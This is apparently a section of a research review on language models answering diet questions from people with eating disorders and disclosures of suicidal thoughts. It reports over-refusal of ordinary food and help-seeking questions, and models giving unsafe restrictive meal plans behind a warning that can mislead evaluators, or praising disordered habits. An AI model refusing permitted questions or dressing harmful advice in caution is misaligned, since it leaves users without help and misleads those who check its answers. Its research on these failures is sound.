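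But some obvious cues are common among healthy people. In the Spanish survey, about 46% of respondents without a diagnosed eating disorder said they were frequently, almost always or always afraid of gaining weight. Suppose all 500 vulnerable users in the example expressed this fear, along with 46% of the other 9,500. The cue would then appear in 4,870 conversations, only about 10% of them with vulnerable users. That is just above the 9% threshold, so a developer who could only answer or refuse would turn away 4,370 ordinary users to protect the 500 vulnerable ones. The calculation is rough, because some of the Spanish respondents may have had an undiagnosed disorder, and people may admit to a fear in a survey that they wouldn't type into a chatbot.

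More specific cues, or several together, would work better, but current models still miss many of them. Wang and colleagues found that high-risk answers were about twice as common when a model was given only the forum question as when it was also given a short profile of the user. Getting better at reading cues also can't help users who don't give any.

A chatbot that asks users whether they are ill can still miss those who hide their illness or don't believe they have one. *Characteristics Associated with Non-Disclosure of Suicidal Ideation in Adults* cites a study of adults who died by suicide, 8% of whom had denied having suicidal thoughts when their doctor asked.

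Questions about behavior work better than questions about diagnoses, because people can describe what they do without calling it an illness. The German researchers used a 22-item questionnaire about the previous 28 days to find 1,273 young people with substantial symptoms, most of whom had never sought help. But the students' answers didn't affect whether they got diet advice. If a chatbot gave or withheld advice based on the answers, people who wanted the advice would have a reason to lie. Most people would also not fill in a long questionnaire to get a list of snacks.

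A single natural question, such as why the user is interested in changing their diet, is much less of a burden. The user might reveal something that changes the answer, and a healthy user loses only a few seconds. If the reply reveals nothing, the chatbot still has to choose an answer for a mix of healthy and at-risk users.

### The cost of refusing more often

A developer who wants to protect the remaining vulnerable users could widen refusal to cover all diet questions, or all questions that mention weight. But over-refusal is already a problem. *OR-Bench* (2024) tested 32 models with 80,000 harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones. According to a later benchmark for health questions, it found a strong rank correlation (0.878) between a model's safety and how often it refused harmless prompts.

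Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) built that later benchmark, *Health-ORSC-Bench*, by having a model rewrite harmful health prompts as harmless ones and keeping those that most of seven safety classifiers accepted. They gave the resulting 31,920 prompts to 30 models. On a hard subset of about 1,000, GPT-5 refused 67% of the prompts overall and 77% of those about self-harm. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 37% of the self-harm prompts, and Qwen-Max refused none.

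These rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because Zhang and colleagues built the hard subset from prompts that at least ten of the models had refused. Some of the prompts are also convoluted enough that a person might hesitate over them. In one, the user wants help making images of skin support an "illusory" story, which sounds like a request to fake medical evidence.

Over-refusal of ordinary medical questions has almost disappeared. *HealMed* (2026) measured refusals in nine languages, counting only replies that declined and offered no substantive information. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of questions and the newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06%. Most of GPT-4o's refusals were in Swahili, where it refused 1.5% of questions, and Zulu, where it refused 2%. A developer who trained a model to refuse diet questions broadly would give up much of this progress.

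Refusing more often also doesn't reliably make a model safer. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models. The share of harmless prompts that each model refused ranged from 0.26% to 40.7%, and was almost unrelated to how often the model gave unsafe answers to harmful prompts (a correlation of −0.03). Airavata refused harmless prompts most often, yet still gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of the harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B refused only 0.8% of harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.16% of harmful ones. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) also found almost no relationship across 72 models that received instructions for a medical robot. On average, the models refused 11.9% of the harmless instructions.

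These results seem to conflict with the strong correlation in *OR-Bench*. The difference probably depends partly on which models were tested and how safety was defined. A test that counts refusals of harmful prompts as safety gives high scores to models that refuse everything, whereas Al Hasan and Biswas also counted a harmless answer to a harmful prompt as safe.

None of these benchmarks tests identical questions from people who differ in risk. Their harmful and harmless prompts differ in wording, so a well-trained model can learn to separate them, as Qwen-2.5-7B largely did. When a vulnerable user and someone not at risk ask the same diet question in the same words, a model can't tell them apart by the question. If 5% of the people asking are vulnerable, refusing everyone means refusing 19 people who are not at risk for each vulnerable user protected.

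Some of the extra refusals would also affect people who are open about their illness. Al Hasan and Biswas give an example in which Llama-3-8B refused to respond to someone who said they were proud to be Jewish, apparently because the model associated the topic with hate speech. A model that had learned to treat any mention of eating disorders as dangerous could make the same mistake with someone describing their recovery. Zhang and colleagues add that people who are repeatedly refused may turn to less reliable sources.

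### When platforms removed recovery posts

Social media companies have already tried broad restrictions on content about eating disorders. For *Conformity of Eating Disorders through Content Moderation* (2020), Feuston, Taylor and Piper interviewed 20 adults with past or current eating disorders whose posts, accounts or communities platforms had removed. One of them, Grace, posted on Instagram about trying to regain weight. Instagram took down one of her selfies because she looked too thin, and she felt ashamed and "unworthy to be seen".

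Others lost material they had been using to get better. Andrea thought of her posts as a diary, and early in recovery she reread them to see how much less often she had obsessive thoughts about weighing herself. Dani opened a new account after Tumblr deleted her blog, but became nervous about interacting with anyone who posted about eating disorders.

Feuston and colleagues sought out people whose content had been removed, so their study can't show how common wrongful removals are. Some participants also belonged to communities that promoted eating disorders, and removing those communities may have protected other people. But the interviews show that a rule meant to protect people with eating disorders can also hurt them.

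The Oversight Board, which reviews decisions by Instagram's owner, Meta, documents two more recent mistakes by Instagram in *Eating Disorder Awareness Posts* (2025). In one post, a user described their experience of an eating disorder, and Meta's automated systems flagged it more than two years later. In the other, a mental health professional advised people on how to talk about those who look thin, with examples of remarks to avoid. Human reviewers decided that both posts broke the rules. Meta removed the first post and part of the second, and barred the professional from livestreaming and advertising for 30 days.

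Both users appealed. In each case a new reviewer found nothing wrong, but the images failed to load for a second reviewer, and Meta let the removal stand. Meta restored the posts only after the board took up the cases. The board asked Meta 14 questions about its policy and enforcement, and Meta answered none of them, so the overall error rate remains unknown.

The Eating Disorders Coalition, a US advocacy group, told the board that automated systems often remove posts that support recovery and leave up posts that promote eating disorders (EDC, 2025). Restrictions can also lead people to evade them. Winecoff and Klyman cite research finding that when Instagram limited searches for certain hashtags that promoted eating disorders, users switched to altered versions. Those who switched took part more actively in the communities, though they may have been the most committed members to begin with.

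When a platform removes a post, the person who wrote it loses the post and any replies from friends, while someone whose question a chatbot refuses can rephrase it or look elsewhere. But a moderator usually has more evidence than a chatbot. The moderator who reviewed the recovery story could see every photo in the post and still got it wrong, whereas a chatbot may have to judge a request for snack ideas from a single sentence.

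## Diet and weight advice given to people with eating disorders

Two experiments published in 2026 tested how language models answer questions about food and weight from people who show signs of an eating disorder. In one, researchers wrote the questions so they could change a single detail at a time. The other used questions people had posted on an online forum. In both, the models gave a lot of harmful advice, and in the forum study they almost never refused.

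### Models react to the name of the illness

For *Food Noise & False Safety*, Giulia Pucci and five colleagues built 11,712 prompts, each combining context about the user with a request. A neutral context gives an ordinary aim, such as eating well or losing weight. A risky context names an eating disorder, sometimes in a misleading statement that makes the request look legitimate. In a neutral request, the user asks what to eat today, asks for a one-day meal plan, or asks whether it is all right to eat a particular food, such as butter. In a risky request, the user asks for a severely restrictive meal plan or for permission to eat something that isn't food.

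The team gave every prompt to three models from 2024: Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1. Each has between seven and nine billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and can run on a single consumer graphics card. Every prompt started a new conversation with no system prompt. A program searched the answers for certain phrases and classified each answer as a full refusal, a partial refusal or no refusal. The table shows how often each model refused fully.

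| Context and request | Qwen 2.5 | Gemma 2 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both neutral | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Neutral context, risky request | 0% | 2% | 16% |
| Risky context, neutral request | 46% | 94% | 46% |
| Both risky | 70% | 83% | 97% |

Changing the context affected refusals much more than changing the request did. The models rarely refused even risky requests when the user mentioned no illness, but Gemma refused nearly all ordinary questions about food when the user named an eating disorder. The models seem to have learned to refuse when an eating disorder is named, which protects only people who disclose a diagnosis. Someone in recovery who mentions their illness and asks for meal ideas may therefore get no help.

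Across all the prompts and models, 64% of answers were full refusals, but about 93% of the prompts named an eating disorder. For the 816 that didn't, the full-refusal rate was 5% for Llama, 4% for Gemma and zero for Qwen. Explicit disclosures are probably far less common in real conversations than in this set of prompts, so the overall rate is a poor guide to how often the models refuse in everyday use.

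Misleading statements affected the models differently. Qwen answered 94% of prompts containing one kind of misleading statement, compared with 48% of prompts with no such statement. Gemma fully refused 97% of those misleading prompts. The type of request may explain some of Qwen's increase, because Qwen answered 96% of all requests for recommendations or meal plans but only 41% of questions about whether the user could eat something.

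### A clinician's ratings of 268 answers

One of the paper's authors, a clinician who specializes in eating disorders, rated 268 of the answers as safe or unsafe. About a quarter of these came from each of the four conditions. The clinician counted an answer as unsafe if it could plausibly sustain restrictive or compulsive eating, even if it also recommended seeing a professional.

The clinician rated all 60 full refusals safe, along with 93 (44.7%) of the 208 answers that gave some kind of advice. Pucci and colleagues report 44.7% as the safe share of all rated answers, but their counts give 153 of 268, or 57%. The next table shows how many of the 208 answers that gave advice were unsafe.

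| Model | Both neutral | Risky request only | Risky context only | Both risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 1 of 23 (4%) | 15 of 21 (71%) | 21 of 23 (91%) | 15 of 22 (68%) |
| Gemma 2 | 7 of 22 (32%) | 15 of 21 (71%) | No advice given | 0 of 7 (0%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 7 of 23 (30%) | 15 of 21 (71%) | 10 of 15 (67%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| All three | 15 of 68 (22%) | 45 of 63 (71%) | 31 of 38 (82%) | 24 of 39 (62%) |

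Qwen's results show most clearly that harm can depend on the reader. Its answers to ordinary questions were unsafe in only one of 23 cases when the user mentioned no eating disorder, but in 21 of 23 when the user named one. A rule based only on the request would have treated both groups the same way.

"Can I eat butter?" is a trivial question for most people, but people with eating disorders may seek reassurance about one food after another. The clinician warned that answering can make them more dependent on outside permission. The models tended to answer directly and then discuss fat, calories or moderation, which gave the user more to worry about.

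Even when there was no sign of illness, the clinician rated 22% of the answers that gave advice as unsafe. The clinician objected to answers that divided foods into healthy and less healthy, or that recommended moderation and portion control to someone who had only asked what to eat. Other clinicians might find this too strict. Wang and colleagues used a medium-risk grade for such advice in the forum study, but here the clinician could choose only between safe and unsafe.

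The models handled obvious physical danger better. The study counts a reply that tells someone not to eat an inedible object as "no refusal" because it answers the question, even though it is the right reply. This probably explains why all seven of Gemma's answers in the last column were safe. This way of counting also makes the refusal rates for risky requests harder to interpret, since refusing is sometimes worse than answering plainly.

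The 268 rated answers don't represent the whole set. The program classified Qwen's replies as refusals for 46% of prompts with a risky context and a neutral request, and for 70% of prompts with both parts risky. But none of the 45 rated answers from those two conditions was a refusal. If the team had drawn the answers at random, the chance of finding no refusals would be far less than one in a billion. Either the team chose the answers in some other way, or the program wrongly counted many of Qwen's replies as refusals. The program matched human labels for 267 of the 268 rated answers, but the team had apparently used the same answers to write the program's rules, so the match doesn't show how well it worked on the rest.

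The clinician who made the safety ratings had also helped plan the study, and no second clinician checked them. A clinician with no stake in the results might have set a different threshold for what counted as safe, particularly for answers to neutral prompts.

The clinician judged that none of the full refusals could do harm, but this doesn't show that refusing is best, because a reply with almost no content contains little that could be harmful. The specialists the team consulted warned that sending people to a factsheet may not help those who are isolated and want someone to take them seriously. They suggested that a chatbot could first ask a reflective question, such as whether the user is sure they want to know. None of the three response categories would have recorded whether a model did that.

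### Warnings followed by advice

In a partial refusal, the model opens with a warning or a referral and then gives the requested content anyway. *Food Noise & False Safety* gives a typical example in which a user mentions anorexia and asks for a meal plan. The model expresses sympathy, recommends a dietitian who specializes in eating disorders, and then provides a full day of meals with measured portions. In a worse case, a model declines to provide a very restrictive plan without professional advice, lists some general guidelines, and then gives a sample plan at the limit the user requested.

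Such answers can mislead both users and evaluators. The opening acknowledges the danger, so a reader may assume that the rest has been adjusted for someone with their condition. A developer who checks answers for a helpline number or a recommendation to see a doctor would also find one. As with the disclaimers that satisfy AILuminate's rule on specialized advice, the warning is added without changing the meal plan.

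Partial refusals were rare, making up 10 of the 268 rated answers and 0.24% of the full set (about 84 of 35,136). But the program looked for answers in which the model first declines and then provides the content anyway. It could count an answer as "no refusal" if the model gave the content directly and only added a caution or a suggestion to consult a professional. The two kinds of answer may look much alike to a reader, so the number of answers that combine a warning with unsafe advice is probably higher than these figures.

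The study doesn't explain why models produce these answers, but the training described earlier is a plausible cause. If judges prefer replies that are useful and replies that show concern, a reward model can learn to give high scores to replies that do both, even when the warning doesn't affect the advice.

### Counting food noise

Clinicians use the term food noise for intrusive, distressing thoughts about food. Pucci and colleagues also use it for language in answers that may encourage such thoughts. They listed words and phrases in several categories, including diet culture (such as "unprocessed"), restriction (such as "limit" and "reduce"), quantities, cooking methods and foods with a healthy reputation. They then counted how many answers contained at least one term from each list and calculated what share of all the words matched.

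When both the context and the request were neutral, diet-culture terms appeared in 79% to 87% of each model's answers, and terms for restriction appeared in 74% to 86%. When both were risky, diet-culture terms appeared in 66% of Qwen's answers, 36% of Gemma's and 3% of Llama's.

Llama's improvement came almost entirely from refusing. Across all its replies, food-noise terms fell from about 9.4% of words under neutral conditions to 0.5% when both parts were risky. Without the full refusals, the share was 9.8%, so when Llama did answer, it wrote much as it would for anyone else. Gemma changed how it wrote, and food-noise terms fell from about 9% to 1.3% of words in the replies where it gave advice. Qwen's share fell to 6.5%.

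Qwen did worse on ordinary questions when users named an eating disorder. Food-noise terms made up 10.1% of the words in its answers, compared with 9.1% when users mentioned no illness. Its answers also tended to include numbers when the request did. When users asked for recommendations or meal plans, calorie terms appeared in 32% of Qwen's answers if both parts of the prompt were neutral and in all of them if both were risky.

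These counts exaggerate the problem in some ways. The lists include bananas, eggs and vegetables, as well as "fresh", "sliced" and "small". Meal suggestions are hard to write without any of these words, and a word count can't distinguish a recipe from a list of permitted foods. Food noise didn't separate safe from unsafe answers very well under neutral conditions, although *Food Noise & False Safety* calls it a useful proxy for safety. Qwen used diet-culture terms more often than the other two models, yet the clinician rated 22 of its 23 answers safe. Comparing one model's answers with and without a disclosure is more informative because the same ordinary words appear in both sets.

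### Questions from an eating disorder forum

Prompts built from templates are easy to compare, but few people write that way. Wang and colleagues, who include Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft from the team that designed Tessa, used posts from an online forum for people with eating disorders. They had a language model pick out posts that asked for help, chose 100 of these at random, and dropped the very short ones, which left 97. Many used slang from eating disorder communities or mentioned feelings such as guilt after eating, which hinted at a disorder even when the writer named no diagnosis.

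The researchers sent each question to three current open-weight models (Gemma 4, Qwen 3.6 and the much larger GLM-5.2), once on its own and 16 more times with a short user profile in front. The profiles imitated those of an eating disorder community on X, with casual remarks about pets, music or games, and about 70% contained an explicit sign of an eating disorder, such as a mention of relapsing. Each profile also gave two of three traits: race, gender and body mass index (BMI). Three races, two genders and two levels of BMI made 16 possible pairs, with six of race and gender, six of race and BMI, and four of gender and BMI.

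This produced 1,649 answers per model. Anthropic's model Claude graded every answer as high, medium or low risk in each of Winecoff and Klyman's seven categories. Flat refusals had a separate grade, which about two of the 4,947 answers received.

The models gave high-risk answers about twice as often without a profile, so the slang and emotional cues in the posts alone did not make them as careful as they could be. A profile raised average safety scores by six to eight points out of 100. An explicit sign of an eating disorder raised the scores by 10 to 14 points compared with the question alone.

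The models did best at avoiding help with hiding symptoms, which a typical content policy forbids. They did worst at avoiding general diet advice and encouragement of disordered behaviors. The result for general advice fits the argument that refusal training misses answers that break no rule. The result for disordered behaviors is more surprising, because most answers that encourage them would break a typical policy. One likely reason is that the requests used the community's own language rather than phrasing that models are trained to refuse. Part of the harm in this study therefore came from ordinary failures of refusal training, and better training of the same kind might prevent some of it.

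Responses scored worse in one category, narrow or stereotyped views of eating disorders, when the profile mentioned an illness. According to Wang and colleagues, models told about the illness gave more cautious advice but often failed to challenge a misconception in the question, for example about who can become ill.

The setting may have influenced the results. The researchers limited answers to 150 words, which leaves little room for either a detailed diet plan or a thoughtful reply. They also instructed the models to tailor answers to the user's needs and preferences, which could have made the models more likely to help with whatever goal the user stated. The forum's users are probably more unwell than most people who ask a chatbot about dieting. The paper describes the forum both as a place that offers support and as a pro-anorexia community, descriptions that suggest rather different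 users.

### How an average can hide a dangerous answer

To calculate the safety score, Wang and colleagues gave each category two points for low risk, one for medium and none for high. With seven categories, an answer can earn at most 14 points:

safety score = (points earned in the seven categories) / 14.

An answer that gives someone practical help with a disordered behavior but does nothing wrong in the other six categories earns 6 × 2 + 0 = 12 out of 14 points, or 86%. An answer with five low-risk ratings and two medium-risk ones also scores 86%, even though it might just be a bit generic, while the first answer could put someone in danger.

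With profiles included, GLM averaged 82.8%, Gemma 79.5% and Qwen 67.7%, so the hypothetical dangerous answer would score above the best model's average. The gain of 10 to 14 percentage points from disclosure equals 1.4 to 2 of the scale's 14 points, roughly what an answer gains when one category improves from high to low risk.

Categories that have little to do with a question may raise the score further. The judge had to grade all seven categories every time, and a question about breakfast gives a model few opportunities to help someone hide an illness. If the judge usually rated irrelevant categories as low-risk, an answer could gain points in several of them regardless of the advice it gave.

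The share of answers with at least one high-risk rating would be a better summary for this purpose. If each of the seven categories independently had a 10% chance of a high-risk rating, and all other ratings were low, the average score would be 90%, but about 52% of answers (1 − 0.9⁷) would have at least one high-risk rating. Real ratings tend to be correlated, because one bad piece of diet advice can fall into several categories, so the true share would be lower. It could still be much larger than a reader would guess from a score of 90%.

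The scores also depend on who grades the answers. A clinician separately graded 90 of them, and agreement with Claude's grades was 0.77 on quadratic weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This measure counts a disagreement between low and high risk four times as heavily as one between neighboring grades. Agreement was highest for negative self-beliefs (0.82) and lowest for narrow views of eating disorders (0.54), so the drop in that last category after disclosure is one of the less certain findings.

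Claude rated the risk lower than the clinician did in 18% of cases and higher in 7%. For help with hiding symptoms, it rated the risk lower in 25% of cases, which weakens the finding that models did best in that category. If the clinician was right, the published scores are too generous. But they may have disagreed in some cases because only Claude saw the users' posts.

### People who don't fit the stereotype

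Wang and colleagues used the matched profiles to check whether models' answers were equally safe for different users. The largest gap by far was for body size. Answers to low-BMI profiles scored about 15 points higher than answers to high-BMI ones with Gemma and GLM, and 25 points higher with Qwen. Answers were also safer for women than for men, and for White users than for Black or Asian users, generally by less than five points. Scores for Black and Asian users did not differ significantly.

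The researchers consider the pattern consistent with a stereotype that eating disorders mainly affect thin, White women. Some of the difference by body size may have a better justification. The low-BMI profiles described someone who was clearly underweight and wanted to lose more weight, which is a strong sign of illness and an immediate physical danger. But the high-BMI profiles came with the same questions, and most also mentioned an eating disorder. A model that is less cautious with people at higher weights may give someone with atypical anorexia advice that worsens the illness.

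Claude, the judge, also saw the profiles, so its own biases could have affected these gaps. If it graded more strictly when a user was underweight, the real gap would be larger than the reported one. The clinician graded only answers to questions without profiles, so nobody has checked Claude's grades on the comparisons where stereotypes matter most.

Pucci and colleagues also varied the user's gender. Llama fully refused 67% of prompts from men, 57% from women and 47% from nonbinary people. If refusal counts as protection, men got more protection than women, the reverse of the pattern in the forum study. The studies used different models and measured different things, so they don't directly contradict each other. All three of Pucci's models refused nonbinary users least often, although the differences were only a few percentage points for Gemma and Qwen. Wang's profiles included only men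 and women.

The name of the disorder had a stronger effect. Llama refused 82% of prompts that mentioned "anorexia nervosa" and 73% of those that mentioned "anorexia", although both terms refer to the same illness. It refused 59% for orthorexia, an unhealthy fixation on eating healthily, and 41% for binge-eating disorder. Pucci's team suggests that models react less to terms that appear less often in their training data. Many people with binge-eating disorder also have a higher weight, so both the name of their illness and their size could put them at a disadvantage.

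### Replies from chatbots and from peers

People with eating disorders asked strangers online for advice long before they asked chatbots, which raises the question of whether chatbots give worse advice. In *Generative AI for Eating Disorders*, Yim, Yoo and colleagues (2025) collected 3,634 posts from eating disorder communities on Reddit and 22,359 replies from other users, all from before the COVID-19 pandemic. They then had versions of GPT, Gemini, Llama and Mistral answer the same posts in the role of a supportive peer.

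The models' replies were generally longer and more polite than the human ones, but also more repetitive and less creative. Empathy varied by model. Clinicians read 100 of the AI replies and found some that favored weight loss, missed emotional cues, gave overgeneralized health advice, or could reinforce disordered behaviors. Every model produced some harmful content.

The study compared AI and human replies only on their language. The clinicians reviewed only the AI replies for harm, so the study can't show which source is safer. Reddit users might well have given more dangerous advice, particularly in communities where many members were ill. The study does show that the weaknesses extend to commercial models such as GPT and Gemini, and that a polite, supportive tone doesn't prevent them.

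### Leading commercial models and longer conversations

Neither of the 2026 experiments included the models behind the most popular chatbots. Pucci's team chose open models partly so that others could repeat the work, since a company can change a commercial model at any time. Wang's models are much newer but also open-weight. Companies such as OpenAI have more resources for safety training and run additional safeguards around their models, so the error rates from these studies may not apply to ChatGPT.

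The company mpathic has tested leading commercial models on an eating disorder benchmark. Clinicians wrote the benchmark's multi-turn conversations, which range from early symptoms to severe illness. Human evaluators judge whether a model detects the risk, assesses its severity correctly and responds appropriately. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that mpathic evaluated six major models, and that some of the eating disorder cues were presented indirectly, as dieting, discipline or fitness. In mpathic's companion test on suicide, the models generally handled explicit risk better than less clear cases.

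GeekWire describes a failure in which a user casually mentioned a habit that was a clear sign of disordered eating, and the model praised it as a "smart mom move" and asked a friendly follow-up question. The user hadn't asked for anything harmful, so the model had no request to refuse. A 2025 commentary in Psychiatric Times argues that chatbots' ready validation can help with some problems but often makes eating disorders worse.

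According to the same coverage, GPT-5.2 was best at helping users think clearly instead of reinforcing bad assumptions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was close behind, and Grok 4.1 and Mistral Medium 3 did worst. That ranking is about reasoning in general, so it doesn't show which model is safest for someone with an eating disorder. Developers have since released newer models, which may do better.

Both experiments also stopped after a single reply. Wang and colleagues tried longer conversations in a pilot, but their simulated users drifted from the original question, so the researchers could not tell what effect the profile had. Stopping early probably makes models look safer than they are. Common Sense Media (2025), which assessed chatbots that teenagers use for mental health support, concluded that strong performance on single messages hides failures in longer exchanges. But the benefit of a model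 asking a good question in its first reply may not appear until a second message.

### Do people follow the advice?

Specialists told Pucci's team that adolescents and young adults with eating disorders sometimes use chatbots instead of other sources of guidance, and one therapist compared the chatbots to an "instructional magazine" for people in the early stages. The specialists were especially concerned about patients who avoid treatment and look for support that won't challenge their beliefs. Chatterjee and Rascoe said on NPR in December 2026 (*People ask AI chatbots for diet advice*) that chatbots' diet advice could be making people's eating disorders worse.

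Chatbot use is common among patients in general. Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* cites an American Psychological Association survey in which as many as 77% of US psychologists said their patients use AI, for purposes ranging from entertainment to self-diagnosis. The figure is a percentage of psychologists, so it doesn't show what share of patients ask about food or weight.

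None of these studies measured what happened to people who read the answers. Burton's *AI may be giving teens bad diet advice* reports on an experiment in which five popular chatbots wrote weight-loss meal plans for teenagers, often with too little food. Rebecca Raeside, a public health researcher at the University of Sydney who was not part of the experiment, pointed out that teenagers hadn't written the prompts. The young people she works with know that chatbots have limits and often check the answers against other information, so a bad plan may go unused.

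That may be less true of someone with anorexia, who could welcome an overly restrictive plan. Bilen, who commented on the meal-plan research, called for studies of how people use such plans in real life and whether their eating changes as a result. To study people who are already ill, researchers would have to observe real conversations and follow the users afterwards, because giving patients advice that might harm them would be unethical.

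## Replies to people who disclose suicidal thoughts

A chatbot can decline to write a diet plan when someone asks for one. But someone who tells a chatbot that they no longer want to be alive may not be asking for anything. They may be saying it for the first time and waiting to see what happens. Refusing such a message only means refusing to talk to them, since there is no dangerous information to withhold.

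Some people ask chatbots for help with harming themselves, and a typical content policy rightly forbids the model to give it. These requests use much the same words as disclosures of suicidal thoughts, so a model that has learned to refuse when those words appear may turn away people who only want to talk. Many messages contain both a disclosure and a request, and the model can then withhold the dangerous information and still respond to the rest.

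Models have refused some harmless questions about suicide while answering riskier ones. The primer *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) describes a 2025 RAND Corporation study in which ChatGPT declined to answer directly any question about getting help, even one about the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts. Gemini wouldn't say how many Americans die by suicide each year. But ChatGPT and Claude answered some questions about lethality directly, which worried the researchers. Such findings date quickly, according to the primer, because developers may have fixed the problems by the time a study appears.

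### Why clinicians keep the conversation going

Asking patients about suicide does not cause suicidal thoughts, despite a common fear that it will, and may reduce them. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the evidence, including a meta-analysis of nearly 50 years of research which found that treatments that addressed suicide explicitly worked better than those that avoided discussing it directly. Continued conversation may also help someone get through a sudden impulse or feel less alone. If the listener seems to pull away, the person may take it as a sign of stigma and stop looking for help.

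Clinicians listen, but they also ask questions to assess risk. One professional interviewed for *Beyond the Single Turn* described asking whether the person has a plan, intends to act on it and has the means to do so, and becoming more concerned with each yes. She might also ask them to rate their intent from one to five. A model that refuses at the first mention of suicide gets none of this information, so it can't distinguish a passing thought from an emergency.

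Judd and colleagues tested whether a model would keep engaging with people who disclosed signs of suicide risk. They recruited 43 US therapists and trainees to play five fictional clients, each of whom revealed seven risk factors one at a time, such as hopelessness or a past suicide attempt. The participants reworded each statement and sent it to OLMo 2 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. After every reply, they recorded whether the model had named the risk, shown concern, encouraged the client to seek support, given a specific resource and invited them to keep talking.

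Across 829 replies, OLMo became less likely to invite further conversation as clients disclosed more. It also often failed to acknowledge the risk factor explicitly. A person in real danger might therefore find its replies more distant as they confided in it.

But each message added one risk factor, so the study can't separate the effect of another disclosure from the effect of a longer conversation. It also tested only one model and only five of the 5,040 possible orders of the seven risk factors.

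*Evaluating the Clinical Safety of LLMs* (2025) compared six chatbots' replies to high-risk disclosures and found that only Claude and Grok 3 routinely invited the user to keep talking. Claude also named the danger every time and had the highest overall score, 0.88 out of 1. Grok 3 scored below 0.5 overall, so a chatbot can invite further conversation and still omit most of what a clinician would want in a reply.

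### Telling models about the risk, or telling them what to do

A model might respond badly to a disclosure because it doesn't recognize it, or because it recognizes it but can't produce a suitable reply. In *Risk and Refusal* (October 2026), Drishti Goel, Soorya Ram Shimgekar and colleagues ran an experiment that helps separate these explanations. They gave eight models 1,504 posts from a Reddit community for people with suicidal thoughts, 1,500 from a social media dataset about self-harm, and 243 from X that human annotators had marked as self-harm.

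Each model answered each post in four conditions: the post alone, with a label, with a protocol, and with both. For the Reddit posts, the labels came from a classifier that looks for themes such as loneliness, self-hatred and feeling like a burden. For the other two collections, the label was only the dataset's note that the post involved self-harm.

The team wrote the protocol with clinicians. It has three levels:

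- In a crisis, the model says that it is concerned, acknowledges the person's distress, and gives contacts for emergency services and the US crisis line. It urges them to reach someone who can be with them, and asks whether they are safe. It gives no general advice and keeps the reply under about 150 words.
- When the risk is elevated but not immediate, the model responds to what the person has described and asks directly about suicidal thoughts. It mentions the crisis line, encourages contact with someone they trust, and may suggest a short coping exercise.
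- Otherwise, the model gives sympathetic, practical help and doesn't bring up suicide unless the post calls for it.

When the model had a label, the label determined the level. Without one, the model had to choose the level itself.

Two model judges, both GPT-5-nano, assessed the replies. The first checked for refusals, which included replies that only sent the person elsewhere or offered sympathy generic enough to fit almost any post. The second applied a 29-item rubric covering inattention, bias, inaccurate information, uncritical agreement and overconfidence. The table gives the results for the Reddit posts, where "flagged" means the second judge found at least one of the 29 faults in a reply.

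| Model | Refused, post alone | Flagged, post alone | Flagged, with label | Flagged, with protocol | Flagged, with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.3% | 39.4% | 56.7% | 3.1% | 2.5% |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 0.7% | 63.9% | 62.6% | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-4-mini | 21.5% | 49.3% | 59.4% | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.4% | 48.8% | 49.9% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.9% | 55.5% | 71.8% | 2.6% | 2.7% |
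| Gemma 3 27B | 0.9% | 51.7% | 64.4% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.5% | 26.5% | 26.7% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.4% | 17.8% | 18.6% | 2.2% | 1.9% |

Most of these models rarely refused, but the judge still found fault with many of their replies. MedGemma, a medical model, had the highest share of flagged replies, yet it refused fewer than 1% of the posts, so a developer who checked only for refusals would have found almost nothing wrong with it. The usual fault was inattention, where the reply missed signs of suicide risk, severe distress or other danger.

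Labels generally reduced refusals in the models that refused most, but didn't improve the answers. On the Reddit posts, the share of flagged replies rose significantly for four of the eight models and fell significantly for none. Llama's refusals dropped from 12.9% to 1.2%, while its flagged replies rose from about 56% to 72%.

The other two collections had significantly fewer flagged replies in five comparisons and significantly more in three. The largest increase was for Gemma on the posts from X. Its rate of inattention roughly halved, but the share of replies with inaccurate information rose from 13.6% to 63.2%. Across these collections, the inaccuracies included irrelevant or unreliable support services and inappropriate advice to escalate.

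The wording of the prompt may explain part of the increase on Reddit. It told models to let the labels guide their sensitivity but not to mention the labels explicitly. This could have led models to avoid mentioning suicide, which the rubric would count as inattention. Inattention accounted for almost the whole increase in all four models that got worse. The experiment shows that a label of this kind isn't enough, but a prompt that encouraged models to name the risk might have worked better.

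The protocol alone significantly reduced flagged replies in 22 of the 24 comparisons (eight models on three collections). The exceptions were gpt-oss and Gemini on the posts from X. With both the protocol and a label, flagged replies fell in all 24 comparisons. The judge flagged 16.9% of Gemini's replies to the X posts when Gemini was given only the post, 16.5% when it was also given the protocol, and 2.1% when it was given both the protocol and the label.

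Gemini probably mistook posts about self-harm for ordinary ones when it had to assess the risk itself, and the label corrected this mistake. If so, recognition matters after all, because a model has to identify which instructions apply before it can follow them.

### Does the rubric favor the protocol?

A fall this large, from more than 50% to about 3%, raises the question of whether the protocol taught the models to help people or only to avoid the rubric's 29 faults. The protocol and the rubric overlap a great deal. The protocol requires the model to say that it is concerned about a crisis, and the rubric's first item penalizes missing signs of suicide risk. Seven items concern inaccurate information, but a crisis reply under the protocol contains hardly any information, and the protocol supplies the phone numbers. Other items penalize failing to refer people to professionals, which the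 protocol requires for anyone at elevated risk or in crisis. A model that sent the same short crisis message to everyone would probably pass nearly every item.

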